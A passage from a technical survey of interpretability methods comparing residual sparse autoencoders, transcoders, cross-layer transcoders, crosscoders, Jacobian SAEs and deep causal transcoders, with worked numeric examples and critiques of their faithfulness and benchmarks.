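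The French example shows why this helps. The slice maps $(a, b)$ to $(1.5a,\, b + \max(0, a-1))$, and the fitted map predicts $(1.5a,\, a/2 - 1/6)$. Suppose the true source is $(2, 0)$ but the first SAE reconstructs it as $(1.8, 0)$. The slice then produces $(2.7, 0.8)$ instead of $(3, 1)$, so an ordinary SAE at the later layer receives an input that is off by $(-0.3, -0.2)$. The ReSAE hook subtracts the map's prediction for $(1.8, 0)$ and gets about $(0, 0.07)$, while the clean residual is about $(0, 0.17)$. The second SAE's input is therefore off by only $(0, -0.1)$. The error in the first coordinate disappears because the map has the right slope there. Half of the error in the second coordinate remains because the map's slope is 0.5 and the true slope above the threshold is 1. The hook doesn't correct the first SAE's error, so even a perfect second SAE would write back $(2.7, 0.8)$ instead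 of $(3, 1)$.

### Reconstruction and cross-entropy on Pythia

Poduval and colleagues trained ReSAEs and ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B with an average of $k$ = 40, 80, 160 or 320 active latents per token. ReSAEs explained less of the variance at every $k$ (0.780 to 0.864, against 0.823 to 0.902 for ordinary SAEs). They explained even less of the variance in the residuals alone (0.696 to 0.832).

Error inherited from the earlier layer's reconstruction probably explains much of the shortfall. Suppose the map accounts for 60% of a layer's variance and the SAE recovers 70% of the rest. If the map received the true earlier activation, the reconstruction would miss $0.4 \times 0.3$, or 12%, of the variance and score 0.88. The actual score is lower because the map receives an imperfect reconstruction of that activation.

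ReSAE decoder directions were less similar to one another than those of ordinary SAEs, as measured by each direction's highest cosine similarity with any other, averaged over the dictionary. The gap was largest at $k = 80$, where the average was 0.189 for ReSAEs and 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. A set of 65,536 random directions in Pythia's 2,048 dimensions would average about 0.1, so neither dictionary consists of near-copies, and residualizing removed roughly a quarter of the excess over chance.

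More surprisingly, ReSAEs gave lower cross-entropy than ordinary SAEs at every $k$ when all four layers were replaced by reconstructions of clean activations (teacher forcing). At $k = 320$, their cross-entropy was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. The rise of 0.138 lowers the probability on the correct token by about 13%. Under sequential replacement, ordinary SAEs were better at very low $k$, and ReSAEs were better at 160 and 320. Poduval and colleagues attribute the low-$k$ result to capacity, because the affine chain cannot recover any part of a residual that the SAE fails to encode. In Gemma 2 9B, where they tested only $k = 160$, ReSAEs did better in both modes at every layer spacing they tried.

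They also introduce a measure called overinteraction, which compares the cost of replacing several layers together with the sum of the costs of replacing each alone:

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}},$$

where $\Delta_S$ is the rise in cross-entropy from replacing the set of layers $S$. Ordinary SAEs had large negative values, especially at low $k$, while ReSAEs were much closer to zero from $k = 80$ upwards. Poduval and colleagues take values near zero as a sign that replacements combine predictably.

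A negative value means that the joint replacement did less damage than the sum of the separate replacements, which isn't bad in itself. If four replacements do 0.5 damage each but 1.2 together, overinteraction is $-0.8$, probably because the four SAEs lose some of the same information, which the model can only lose once. That would fit the redundancy that ReSAE aims to remove. However, the measure also moves toward zero when each replacement does less damage. With 0.05 each and 0.12 together, the same proportional overlap would give $-0.08$. Dividing overinteraction by the sum of the individual damages would distinguish less overlap from less damage per replacement.

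### Tests of the latents

Reconstruction scores don't measure the quality of individual latents, so Poduval and colleagues also ran several SAEBench tests. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents identify a labelled concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The tester picks the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a linear classifier on them alone, and reports its accuracy. With five latents and $k = 40$, ReSAEs scored 0.879 on Pythia and ordinary SAEs scored 0.849. At $k = 320$, the scores were nearly equal.

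Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a separate classifier for each class. The tester sets the latents most relevant to one class to zero. The score is the drop in accuracy of that class's classifier minus the average drop in the others. A high score means that a small group of latents represents the class and little else. The tester can choose $n$ latents from all the layers together (a global budget) or $n$ from each layer ($4n$ in total on Pythia). With the per-layer budget, ReSAEs did better on Pythia up to $k = 160$ and about equally well at 320.

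How large does a gap have to be to mean anything? Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on one unchanged SAE for Gemma 2 2B and calculated the smallest difference that evaluation noise alone would rarely produce. Those thresholds give a rough guide to the results on Gemma 2 9B, where Poduval and colleagues used seven layers and $k = 160$:

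| Test | Ordinary SAE | ReSAE | Difference | Chanin's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.786 | 0.840 | +0.054 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 2 latents | 0.817 | 0.859 | +0.042 | – |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.865 | 0.901 | +0.036 | 0.012 |
| TPP, global budget | 0.121 | 0.118 | −0.003 | 0.039 to 0.083 |
| TPP, per-layer budget | 0.220 | 0.252 | +0.032 | 0.039 to 0.083 |

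The probing gains exceed the thresholds, but the TPP gain does not. The thresholds leave out variation between training runs, which can matter a lot. When Chanin trained four similar SAE variants from three random seeds each, a different variant scored best on one-latent probing for each seed.

Ordinary SAEs usually score higher on spurious correlation removal (SCR). The tester trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only men in one profession and only women in another, so that it learns gender along with profession. The tester then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and checks the classifier on balanced data, without retraining it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means this recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 means it recovers none. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs had the higher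 mean score at all four values of $k$ and under both budgets. But their best mean was only 0.045, so neither method recovered much of the lost accuracy. At $k = 160$ with the per-layer budget, both methods made the classifier worse, with ReSAEs scoring $-0.124$ and ordinary SAEs $-0.013$.

Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing ReSAE latents at several layers at once can also remove useful information. The affine chain may be one reason. If edits pass through it, setting a latent to zero at layer 0 also changes the reconstructions at layers 6, 12 and 18. Ordinary SAE reconstructions at those layers have no such link to layer 0.

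SCR and TPP may not deserve much weight. Chanin also tested the measures on artificial activations with known features, and a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, TPP scores fell during training whenever the test removed 50 or more latents. Chanin recommends avoiding both. Sparse probing did better: on tasks involving features the SAE had room to learn, its scores correlated with the accuracy of the recovered directions at 0.48 to 0.87. So the strongest feature-level evidence for ReSAE comes from probing, and the SCR results are weaker evidence against it than they first appear.

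Probing is useful for measuring how cleanly a few latents isolate a concept, but it does not measure whether the slice computed that concept.

### Do the features follow the computation?

Poduval and colleagues take lower explained variance together with better cross-entropy as evidence that residualizing moves capacity away from directions that only carry information forward and towards those that the next layers use. Several other explanations are possible.

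The most serious is that the sparsity budgets differ. Expanding the reconstruction at layer 18 gives

$$\hat h^{(4)} = \hat r^{(4)} + A_3 \hat r^{(3)} + A_3 A_2 \hat r^{(2)} + A_3 A_2 A_1 \hat h^{(1)} + \text{constant}.$$

Each of the four sparse codes has $k$ active latents on average, so this vector draws on $4k$ of them, while an ordinary SAE at layer 18 has only $k$. The two methods use the same total across all four layers, but that doesn't make the comparison fair. Once the stream at layer 18 has been replaced at every token, the rest of the model depends on nothing else. Cross-entropy under teacher forcing therefore tests only the layer-18 reconstruction, for which the ReSAE uses four times as many active latents. With seven layers and $k = 160$, as in one of the Gemma runs, the last layer's reconstruction draws on 1,120 latents instead of 160.

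The chain lets information bypass the later SAEs. In sequential replacement, an ordinary SAE must compress the whole stream into $k$ latents again at every chosen layer. The ReSAE hook passes the predictable part through and compresses only the remainder.

Poduval and colleagues compare ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs at equal $k$. It would be fairer to compare a ReSAE at $k = 40$ with an ordinary SAE at $k = 160$, and a ReSAE at $k = 80$ with an ordinary SAE at $k = 320$. Their sweep includes the SAEs needed for both comparisons, at least on Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing new methods over a range of sparsities because many of their measures depend strongly on how many latents are active.

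The budget probably doesn't fully explain the result. Extra latents should also raise explained variance, but the ReSAEs' explained variance was lower at every $k$. Unless layer 18 differs from the overall figures, the ReSAE reconstruction seems to have kept less of the activation but more of what matters for the model's predictions. However, this result concerns the reconstruction as a whole, and part of every later reconstruction comes from the affine map.

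This matters because, as the French example showed, the map can capture newly computed content, mainly when a feature is common. The feature is then attributed to latents at the earlier layer, which had not computed it. Low cross-entropy cannot rule out this error, because the full reconstruction adds the map's prediction back and the model behaves normally.

There is also evidence from another method that cross-entropy and feature quality can come apart. Some researchers train SAEs "end to end", which means optimizing them partly for the effect of their reconstructions on the model's output. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that such SAEs matched others on cross-entropy but scored notably lower on TPP, SCR and two further SAEBench tests. One is RAVEL, which checks whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing related ones, such as making the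 model treat Paris as a Japanese city where people still speak French. The other looks for feature absorption, where a latent for a general concept fails on some examples because a more specific latent has taken them over. (The TPP and SCR results are again open to Chanin's criticisms.)

Two simple controls would help settle the matter. Running the affine chain with the later SAEs switched off would show how much of the recovered cross-entropy comes from the map and the layer-0 dictionary. The second control would give an ordinary SAE at layer 18 the same $4k$ latents. As of October 2026 there appear to be no independent replications of ReSAE and no later methods that train SAEs on cross-layer residuals, so the evidence comes from one paper, two models and a few layer sets.

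## Transcoders and the map from a layer's input to its update

ReSAEs and sublayer SAEs reconstruct their input vectors. A transcoder has the harder task of predicting a sublayer's output from the sublayer's input. It therefore decomposes the update function. In practice, the sublayer is nearly always an MLP.

Write $x$ for the MLP's input and $y$ for its output. A transcoder and an SAE on the MLP's output then differ in a single symbol:

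| | SAE on the output | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}})$ | $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$ |
| Prediction | $\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$ | $\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Loss | $\lVert y - \hat y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ | $\lVert y - \hat y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ |

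An SAE latent's encoder row detects a pattern in the update, while a transcoder latent's encoder row detects the pattern in the input that triggers the update. The transcoder latent's decoder column is the vector it adds. In the two-dimensional French example, the MLP adds $0.5a$ to the evidence for French and $\max(0, a-1)$ to "reply in French". Two transcoder latents reproduce this exactly. One has activation $\max(0, 0.5a)$ and writes along $(1, 0)$, and the other has activation $\max(0, a-1)$ and writes along $(0, 1)$.

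### A fixed weight times an activation

A latent in an SAE before an MLP affects a latent in an SAE after it through the MLP's neurons. The size of the effect depends on which neurons are active, so a measurement on one prompt doesn't carry over to others. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that matters for a later latent on some input. That result doesn't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect.

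Transcoders get around this because the nonlinearity now sits inside each latent. When latent $i$ of an earlier transcoder has activation $z_i$, it adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. Latent $j$ of a later transcoder multiplies the stream by its encoder row $w_j$ before applying its ReLU. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot w_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product uses nothing but trained weights, so it is the same on every prompt.

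If $d_i = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $w_j = (1, 0.5)$, the weight is $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$. Latent $i$ then contributes 5.5 on a token where $z_i = 5$ and 2.2 on a token where $z_i = 2$. If latent $j$ has a bias of $-3$ and receives nothing else, its activation is 2.5 on the first token and 0 on the second. The contribution is strictly proportional to $z_i$, a property that Ge and colleagues, who proposed the same formula in the same year, call edge invariance. The activation of latent $j$ also depends on everything else that reaches it. If the main contributor to a latent appears again in a different text, the latent should usually become active again, unless something new suppresses it.

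Many transcoders read the MLP's input after the model has rescaled it, so the weight is fixed only up to the rescaling factor, which differs from token to token. The formula also covers only the direct path through the residual stream. Paths through attention heads and intermediate latents need their own terms.

Because the weights are fixed, a researcher can study a latent without looking at any text. Multiplying the latent's encoder row by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives a score for each token. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers also ran blind case studies, in which they worked out what a latent detects without reading the prompts. In one, they traced the inputs to a layer-8 latent back to semicolons, surnames,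 years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the latent marks semicolons in academic citations, and its top examples, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this.

### Skip, cross-layer and paired designs

Later designs change what the latents read or what they have to reconstruct.

| Method | Reads and reconstructs | Change it decomposes | Left in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip transcoder | An MLP's input; its output | The nonlinear part of the update function | Nonlinear structure that a few latents can't express |
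| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at each layer; the outputs of that MLP and all later ones | The update functions of all the MLPs jointly | The missed part of each MLP's update |
| Crosscoder | Several layers' activations; the same activations | None directly: it describes the layers on both sides of a change | Whatever is too faint at every layer to earn a latent |
| Jacobian SAEs | An MLP's input and output, each with its own SAE | The slopes of the update function | What each SAE misses on its own side |

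**Skip transcoders** add a linear path from input to output:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose introduced the design in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) and reported that the extra path lowers reconstruction error without making the latents harder to interpret. In the French example, the path can account for the growth in $a$, so the latents can represent "reply in French" instead. Edges between latents also stay fixed, because a matrix between two directions only changes the edge's weight.

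But the linear path can also absorb what the MLP has newly computed, much as the affine map did for ReSAEs. If $a$ is 0, 1 and 2 equally often, the best linear fit to the new feature has a mean squared error of 1/18. A latent that reproduces the feature exactly would remove that error but add an average penalty of $\lambda/3$. At $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is larger than the error, so training would approximate the feature with the linear path alone and no latent would represent it. This problem again mainly affects common features, and a design such as TopK, which has no penalty on activation size, would behave differently.

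**Cross-layer transcoders** (CLTs) address a different nuisance. If five MLPs in a row each strengthen the same feature, five separate transcoders will each learn a latent for it, and a diagram of the computation will contain a chain of near-copies. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each latent read the stream at one layer and write to the outputs of the MLP there and of every later MLP:

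$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z_{\ell'}.$$

A model with 17 MLPs then needs 153 decoder matrices, where ordinary transcoders need 17, but the paths in the diagrams get shorter. With ten million latents in total, the CLT's average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents, and the CLT collapsed that path into latents at layer 1.

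The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. A CLT with thirty million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token. When Ameisen and colleagues trace a particular prompt, they add the missing part of each update back in as an "error node", a fixed vector that affects later nodes but has no inputs. They also hold attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. The result reproduces the model's output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right. For one request for malware, written in scrambled capital letters, the trace on the scrambled tokens consisted almost entirely of error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the model's refusal.

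**Crosscoders**, the multi-layer SAEs of Lindsey and colleagues, have this form:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b^{\ell}.$$

The encoder reads early and late layers together, so an activation can depend on layers the model has not computed yet, and this version therefore can't replace part of a running model. Its loss, like an ordinary SAE's, favours features already in the stream over small updates. The version around a single MLP is closer to a transcoder, because its latents read only the MLP's input and have to predict its output.

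**Jacobian SAEs** keep the original MLP. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on the MLP's input and one on its output. They then consider the function that decodes the input latents, runs the MLP and encodes the result as output latents. The Jacobian of this function has one entry for each pair of latents, the slope of the output latent with respect to the input latent. An extra loss term pushes most of these entries to zero, so that each output latent depends on few input latents. With TopK SAEs, only $k \times k$ entries can be nonzero on any token, which makes the penalty practical to compute. They report that Jacobians can be made sparser in trained language models than in the same architectures with random weights, so the sparsity probably reflects something the models learned. An edge between two latents is the slope on a particular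 input, so it can change between inputs. In the French example, the slope from $a$ to the new feature is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, whereas a transcoder would have one weight for both cases and put the threshold inside the latent.

### Attention and whole layers

All of these methods leave attention patterns unexplained. This hardly matters for some prompts, but for others it leaves out the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The diagram traced the answer "B" back to a latent for tokens after "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that selection happened in attention.

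Attention scores do have a decomposition into latents, but it runs over pairs. Ge and colleagues write the score between two tokens, before the model turns scores into weights, as

$$\sum_{p,q} z_p\, z'_q \,\big(d_p^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_q\big),$$

where $z$ belongs to the token that is attending, $z'$ to the one it attends to, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's own matrices. Here too the bracket is constant across inputs. They used it on a text in which GPT-2 Small meets "WebM" and later sees "Web" again. An induction head copies "M" from the earlier occurrence. The pairs that contributed most to its attention score combined a "Web" latent at the current token with a "the previous token was Web" latent at the earlier "M". The drawback is the number of pairs. With a hundred active latents on each side, there are ten thousand for every two tokens and every head.

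Another option is to replace attention itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates an attention sublayer with a much larger set of simple heads, only a few of which are active on any token. A standard transcoder can't approximate attention or a whole layer, because it reads only one token's vector, while attention also uses vectors from other tokens. Deep causal transcoders span many layers, but despite the name they model the response to an added vector, not the update function.

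### Public transcoders and replacement tests

Researchers no longer have to train their own transcoders. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides them for its Gemma 3 models, including skip and cross-layer versions, alongside SAEs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses a set that Hanna and Ameisen released for the Qwen-3 family, with 163,840 latents per transcoder at every model size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders of the same width. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders.

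A demanding test is sequential replacement, with transcoders in place of every MLP. *Circuit Tracing* reports that the largest CLT for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. (The prompts excluded easy cases: the original had to be right but less than 80% confident.)

Image models seem to tolerate having their MLPs replaced with transcoders better than language models do. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced all twelve MLPs of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. On a set of icons, the top answer stayed the same in 90.2% of cases, and accuracy fell from 74.3% to 72.9%. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 and got pictures that were qualitatively the same, though not identical. Choosing among icon labels is easier than choosing among tens of thousands of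 tokens, so these figures don't show that the image transcoders are better.

### Same outputs, different mechanism

Replacement tests compare outputs on ordinary inputs, so a transcoder could pass all of them and still compute those outputs differently from the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this concern, called mechanistic faithfulness, would remain even with zero error on the training text.

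*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes an activation. The description may be awkward, but it isn't misleading about what is there as long as it reconstructs the activation. A transcoder implies a causal account, which can be false. Errors in that account matter most away from the training data, including in any run where someone intervenes.

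Olah's demonstration uses a model that computes absolute values, $y_i = \lvert x_i \rvert$, with two ReLU neurons per coordinate, one for positive inputs and one for negative. A transcoder trained on sparse random input vectors finds the correct latents. Olah then made 5% of the data copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that activates on $p$ and outputs $p$, although the model uses the same computation for $p$ as for any other point. It did so because training favours sparsity, and the extra latent can replace three active latents with one. The effect needed both the repetition and the sparsity pressure, and increased with their product.

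Suppose the extra latent is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes 1 to each of the three coordinates, while the ordinary latents stay off nearby. The transcoder's output is correct at $p$, but at $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, \dots)$ the latent's activation is 0.7, so the transcoder returns 0.7 in each of the three coordinates where the model returns 0.9. Even at $p$, the transcoder misrepresents how the outputs depend on the inputs. In the model, each output depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian for the three coordinates is the identity matrix. The latent's Jacobian is a matrix of ones because each output responds to all three inputs. The cosine similarity between the two flattened matrices is 0.58.

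Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison on a real transcoder from the Gemma Scope release for Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between its Jacobian and the MLP's. This means the transcoder's Jacobian, scaled to fit as well as possible, would account for about 9% (the cosine squared) of the MLP's. The latents that closely match single MLP neurons scored as high on their own as the full transcoder, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05.

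Superposition could explain the low total of 0.3. Olah expects it to blur the Jacobian, so that even a good transcoder shouldn't match it perfectly. Suppose a true feature is spread evenly over ten active neurons, with weight vectors at right angles and equal slopes. The MLP's Jacobian is then a sum of ten equal pieces, and a latent that reads and writes exactly the right direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with it. A latent that copies one of the ten neurons also scores 0.32, so blurring doesn't explain why the latents that don't resemble neurons do so much worse than the ones that do.

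Retraining gives another reason to distrust latents that don't resemble neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the latents that appeared in both. At a width of 32,000, about 9,800 latents recurred, of which 7,600 matched neurons. At a width of one million, only 22,000 recurred, and just under half matched neurons. The rest are stable latents that a list of neurons would miss, and the paper does not identify them. In the TopK transcoders, many non-neuron latents had also barely moved from their random starting directions. That seems to depend on the training method, since most active latents in a JumpReLU transcoder did move.

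### Cross-layer shortcuts

The objection is more serious for CLTs, because their latents can skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small Boolean model with a known mechanism. The CLT replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones that gave the same outputs. Suppose a model first checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, then checks in the next layer whether both are true. Four of the sixteen possible combinations of binary inputs give "yes". A CLT can assign each of the four an early latent that writes the final answer directly, and the second layer then appears to do nothing.

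The sparsity penalty encourages a single latent to write to several layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, the penalty for a latent with activation $z$ is proportional to $\tanh(c\,\lVert d \rVert z)$, where $d$ joins the latent's decoder columns for all layers into one vector. If a latent writes to one layer and $c\,\lVert d \rVert z = 2$, the tanh is 0.964. If it writes equally strongly to four layers, $\lVert d \rVert$ doubles and the tanh rises only to 0.999. With four separate latents, each writing to one layer, the tanh values would sum to 3.86. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers therefore adds little to its penalty, whether or not the model itself takes several steps to compute those writes.

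Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a case in the Copenhagen prompt, where ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers but the CLT diagram did not. They point out that the CLT is unfaithful if the model really does this. It may not, because the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the ordinary transcoders. In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary evidence that the more a latent writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron.

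### Replies to the objection

An ordinary transcoder uses one layer of ReLUs to predict one MLP's output from its true input. This arguably limits how differently the transcoder can compute that output, but doesn't guarantee that it computes it the same way. Olah compares the constraint to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which probably forces them to be the same algorithm. His toy model shows that the constraint on transcoders isn't strong enough to ensure this, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen it further.

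*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. On the same MLP, a transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than an SAE's, and the average cosine similarity between its decoder columns and the true vectors was 52.6% higher. This is good evidence that using the MLP's input helps, but it is a best case because the MLP already has the form that a transcoder assumes.

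Olah's proposed remedy is to train for the mechanism directly by adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing whole Jacobians would be too expensive, so the penalty compares their effect on random vectors $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v \,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \rVert_2^2.$$

In the absolute-value model this removed the memorising latent, though the neighbouring latents remained slightly rotated. A transcoder might artificially improve the Jacobian, with little loss of sparsity, by learning latents that have steep slopes but are barely active. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and the result covers only a toy model.

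Most researchers instead check their diagrams by intervening on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents and compared the effects on later latents with the influence predicted by the diagram, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also perturbed the CLT version and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effect. These results support using a diagram to predict effects a layer or two ahead, but give much less support for predictions ten layers ahead.

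Neurons can be used instead of transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than either kind of transcoder, even after discarding weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. They then added a single trained matrix after the most active neurons, which kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original than transcoders did, although it still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Transcoders therefore seem to use some of their capacity on parts of the update that don't affect the model's predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the transcoder latents that mattered for addition were mostly copies of neurons, and ablating their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

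Transcoder latents capture some features that no single neuron captures. In a test on 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Gemma 3 4B has no neuron specific to "red" at the layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. It uses three neurons that each also respond to several other things, and the transcoder combines two to four neurons into latents that respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations.

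One compromise is to initialize the encoder rows to neuron directions plus a little noise. At a width of 256,000, this raised the share of latents with at least a moderate match to a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. These results don't prove that the latents are faithful. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured faithfulness only through slopes, and did not test how well these transcoders predict the effect of a perturbation large enough to change the model's behavior.

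## Approximating many layers with one hidden layer

Deep causal transcoders (DCTs), which Mack introduced in December 2024, model the effect of an intervention directly, without modeling the individual sublayers. They decompose the response map $\Delta(\theta)$, which is the change caused by adding the vector $\theta$ at every token. DCTs developed from a simpler method that used only the size of that change.

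### Searching for the largest response

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for vectors of a fixed length $R$ that change the target layer as much as possible. Write $Z_{i,\tau}(\theta)$ for the target-layer activation at token $\tau$ of prompt $i$ when $\theta$ is present at the source. They solve

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{\tau} \lVert Z_{i,\tau}(\theta) - Z_{i,\tau}(0) \rVert^{p} \Big)^{1/q}.$$

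With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the objective is the total squared change. Raising $p$ to 4 favours vectors that affect only a few tokens. Researchers don't have to specify a behaviour in advance. Gradient ascent can reach different vectors from different random starts. To get a varied set, Mack and Turner train the vectors one at a time, keeping each orthogonal to the earlier ones.

The argument for the method is that most directions hardly affect later layers. A random vector of the same length usually changes only the wording of the model's answer slightly, if it changes anything. So when a vector of that length has an unusually large effect downstream, the later layers probably use its direction for something. At least some of the vectors were useful. One, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen-1.8B on other instances of the task from 11% to 63%.

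A large response does not show that the vector stands for a single feature, though. Take the two overlapping directions from the superposition example, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose the slice writes the first feature along the first axis of the target layer and the second feature along the second axis:

$$\Delta(\theta) = \big( (v_1 \cdot \theta)^k,\ (v_2 \cdot \theta)^k \big).$$

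The response is linear when $k = 1$ and more sharply curved as $k$ grows. The blend halfway between the two directions is $(0.894, 0.447)$, which has a dot product of 0.894 with each. The squared length of the response to a vector of length 1 is then:

| $k$ | At $v_1$ or $v_2$ | At the blend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

For $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, the blend gives the largest response, so the search returns a mixture of the two features. At $k = 3$, the response has a peak about 7 degrees from each true direction, and at $k = 4$ the peaks are less than 2 degrees away. The right-angle constraint also adds an error, because even if the first vector were exactly $(1, 0)$, the second would have to be $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$.

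### The response as a sum of shallow circuits

A DCT models where the response goes as well as how large it is. Mack's hypothesis is that many high-level behaviours depend on shallow circuits spread over several layers. In the French example, some layer writes "this text is French", and a later MLP reads that direction, applies a threshold and writes "reply in French". If both steps happen inside the slice, the circuit adds its own term to the response. On this view the response to a unit vector $\theta$ at scale $R$ has the form

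$$\Delta(R\theta) = \sum_{\ell} f_\ell(v_\ell \cdot \theta)\, u_\ell + \varepsilon(\theta).$$

Here $v_\ell$ is an input direction at the source layer, $u_\ell$ is an output direction at the target layer, and $f_\ell$ is a curve describing how strongly the input direction drives the output direction. The remainder $\varepsilon$ covers everything that does not fit this form, including any computation that needs many steps.

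The hypothesis also gives a reason to use a long slice. Between neighbouring layers a network may compute a great many intermediate quantities that nothing later uses, and the effects of random perturbations tend to die away with depth. Whatever still shows up ten layers later is more likely to matter. (A slice can also be too long for a shallow model to describe, a trade-off that belongs with the choice of layers.)

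The DCT itself is a network with one hidden layer,

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, \sigma(v_\ell \cdot \theta)\, u_\ell, \qquad \lVert u_\ell \rVert = \lVert v_\ell \rVert = 1,\quad \alpha_\ell \ge 0.$$

Mack tried linear ($\sigma(x) = x$), quadratic ($\sigma(x) = x^2$), and exponential ($\sigma(x) = e^x - 1$) choices of $\sigma$. Every unit uses the same $\sigma$, so training can adjust only each unit's directions and its strength $\alpha_\ell$. Unlike an SAE or a transcoder, a DCT has no sparsity penalty and is not trained to reconstruct activations.

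The earlier search measured the change on each token of each prompt and then added up the sizes, whereas a DCT averages the changes before measuring their size. If a vector shifts the target by $(1, 0)$ on one prompt and by $(-1, 0)$ on another, the shifts add up to a large effect in the search but cancel in the DCT. Averaging therefore favours vectors that have the same effect across tokens and prompts. Mack expects it to give slightly better generalization and less diversity, but did not test this systematically.

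### Matching derivatives instead of samples

Fitting $\hat\Delta$ by ordinary regression on the responses to random vectors is very inefficient in 4,096 dimensions. A random unit vector typically has a dot product of about 0.016 with any given input direction, so a quadratic unit would output about 0.0002, and nearly every sample would provide almost no information about that unit.

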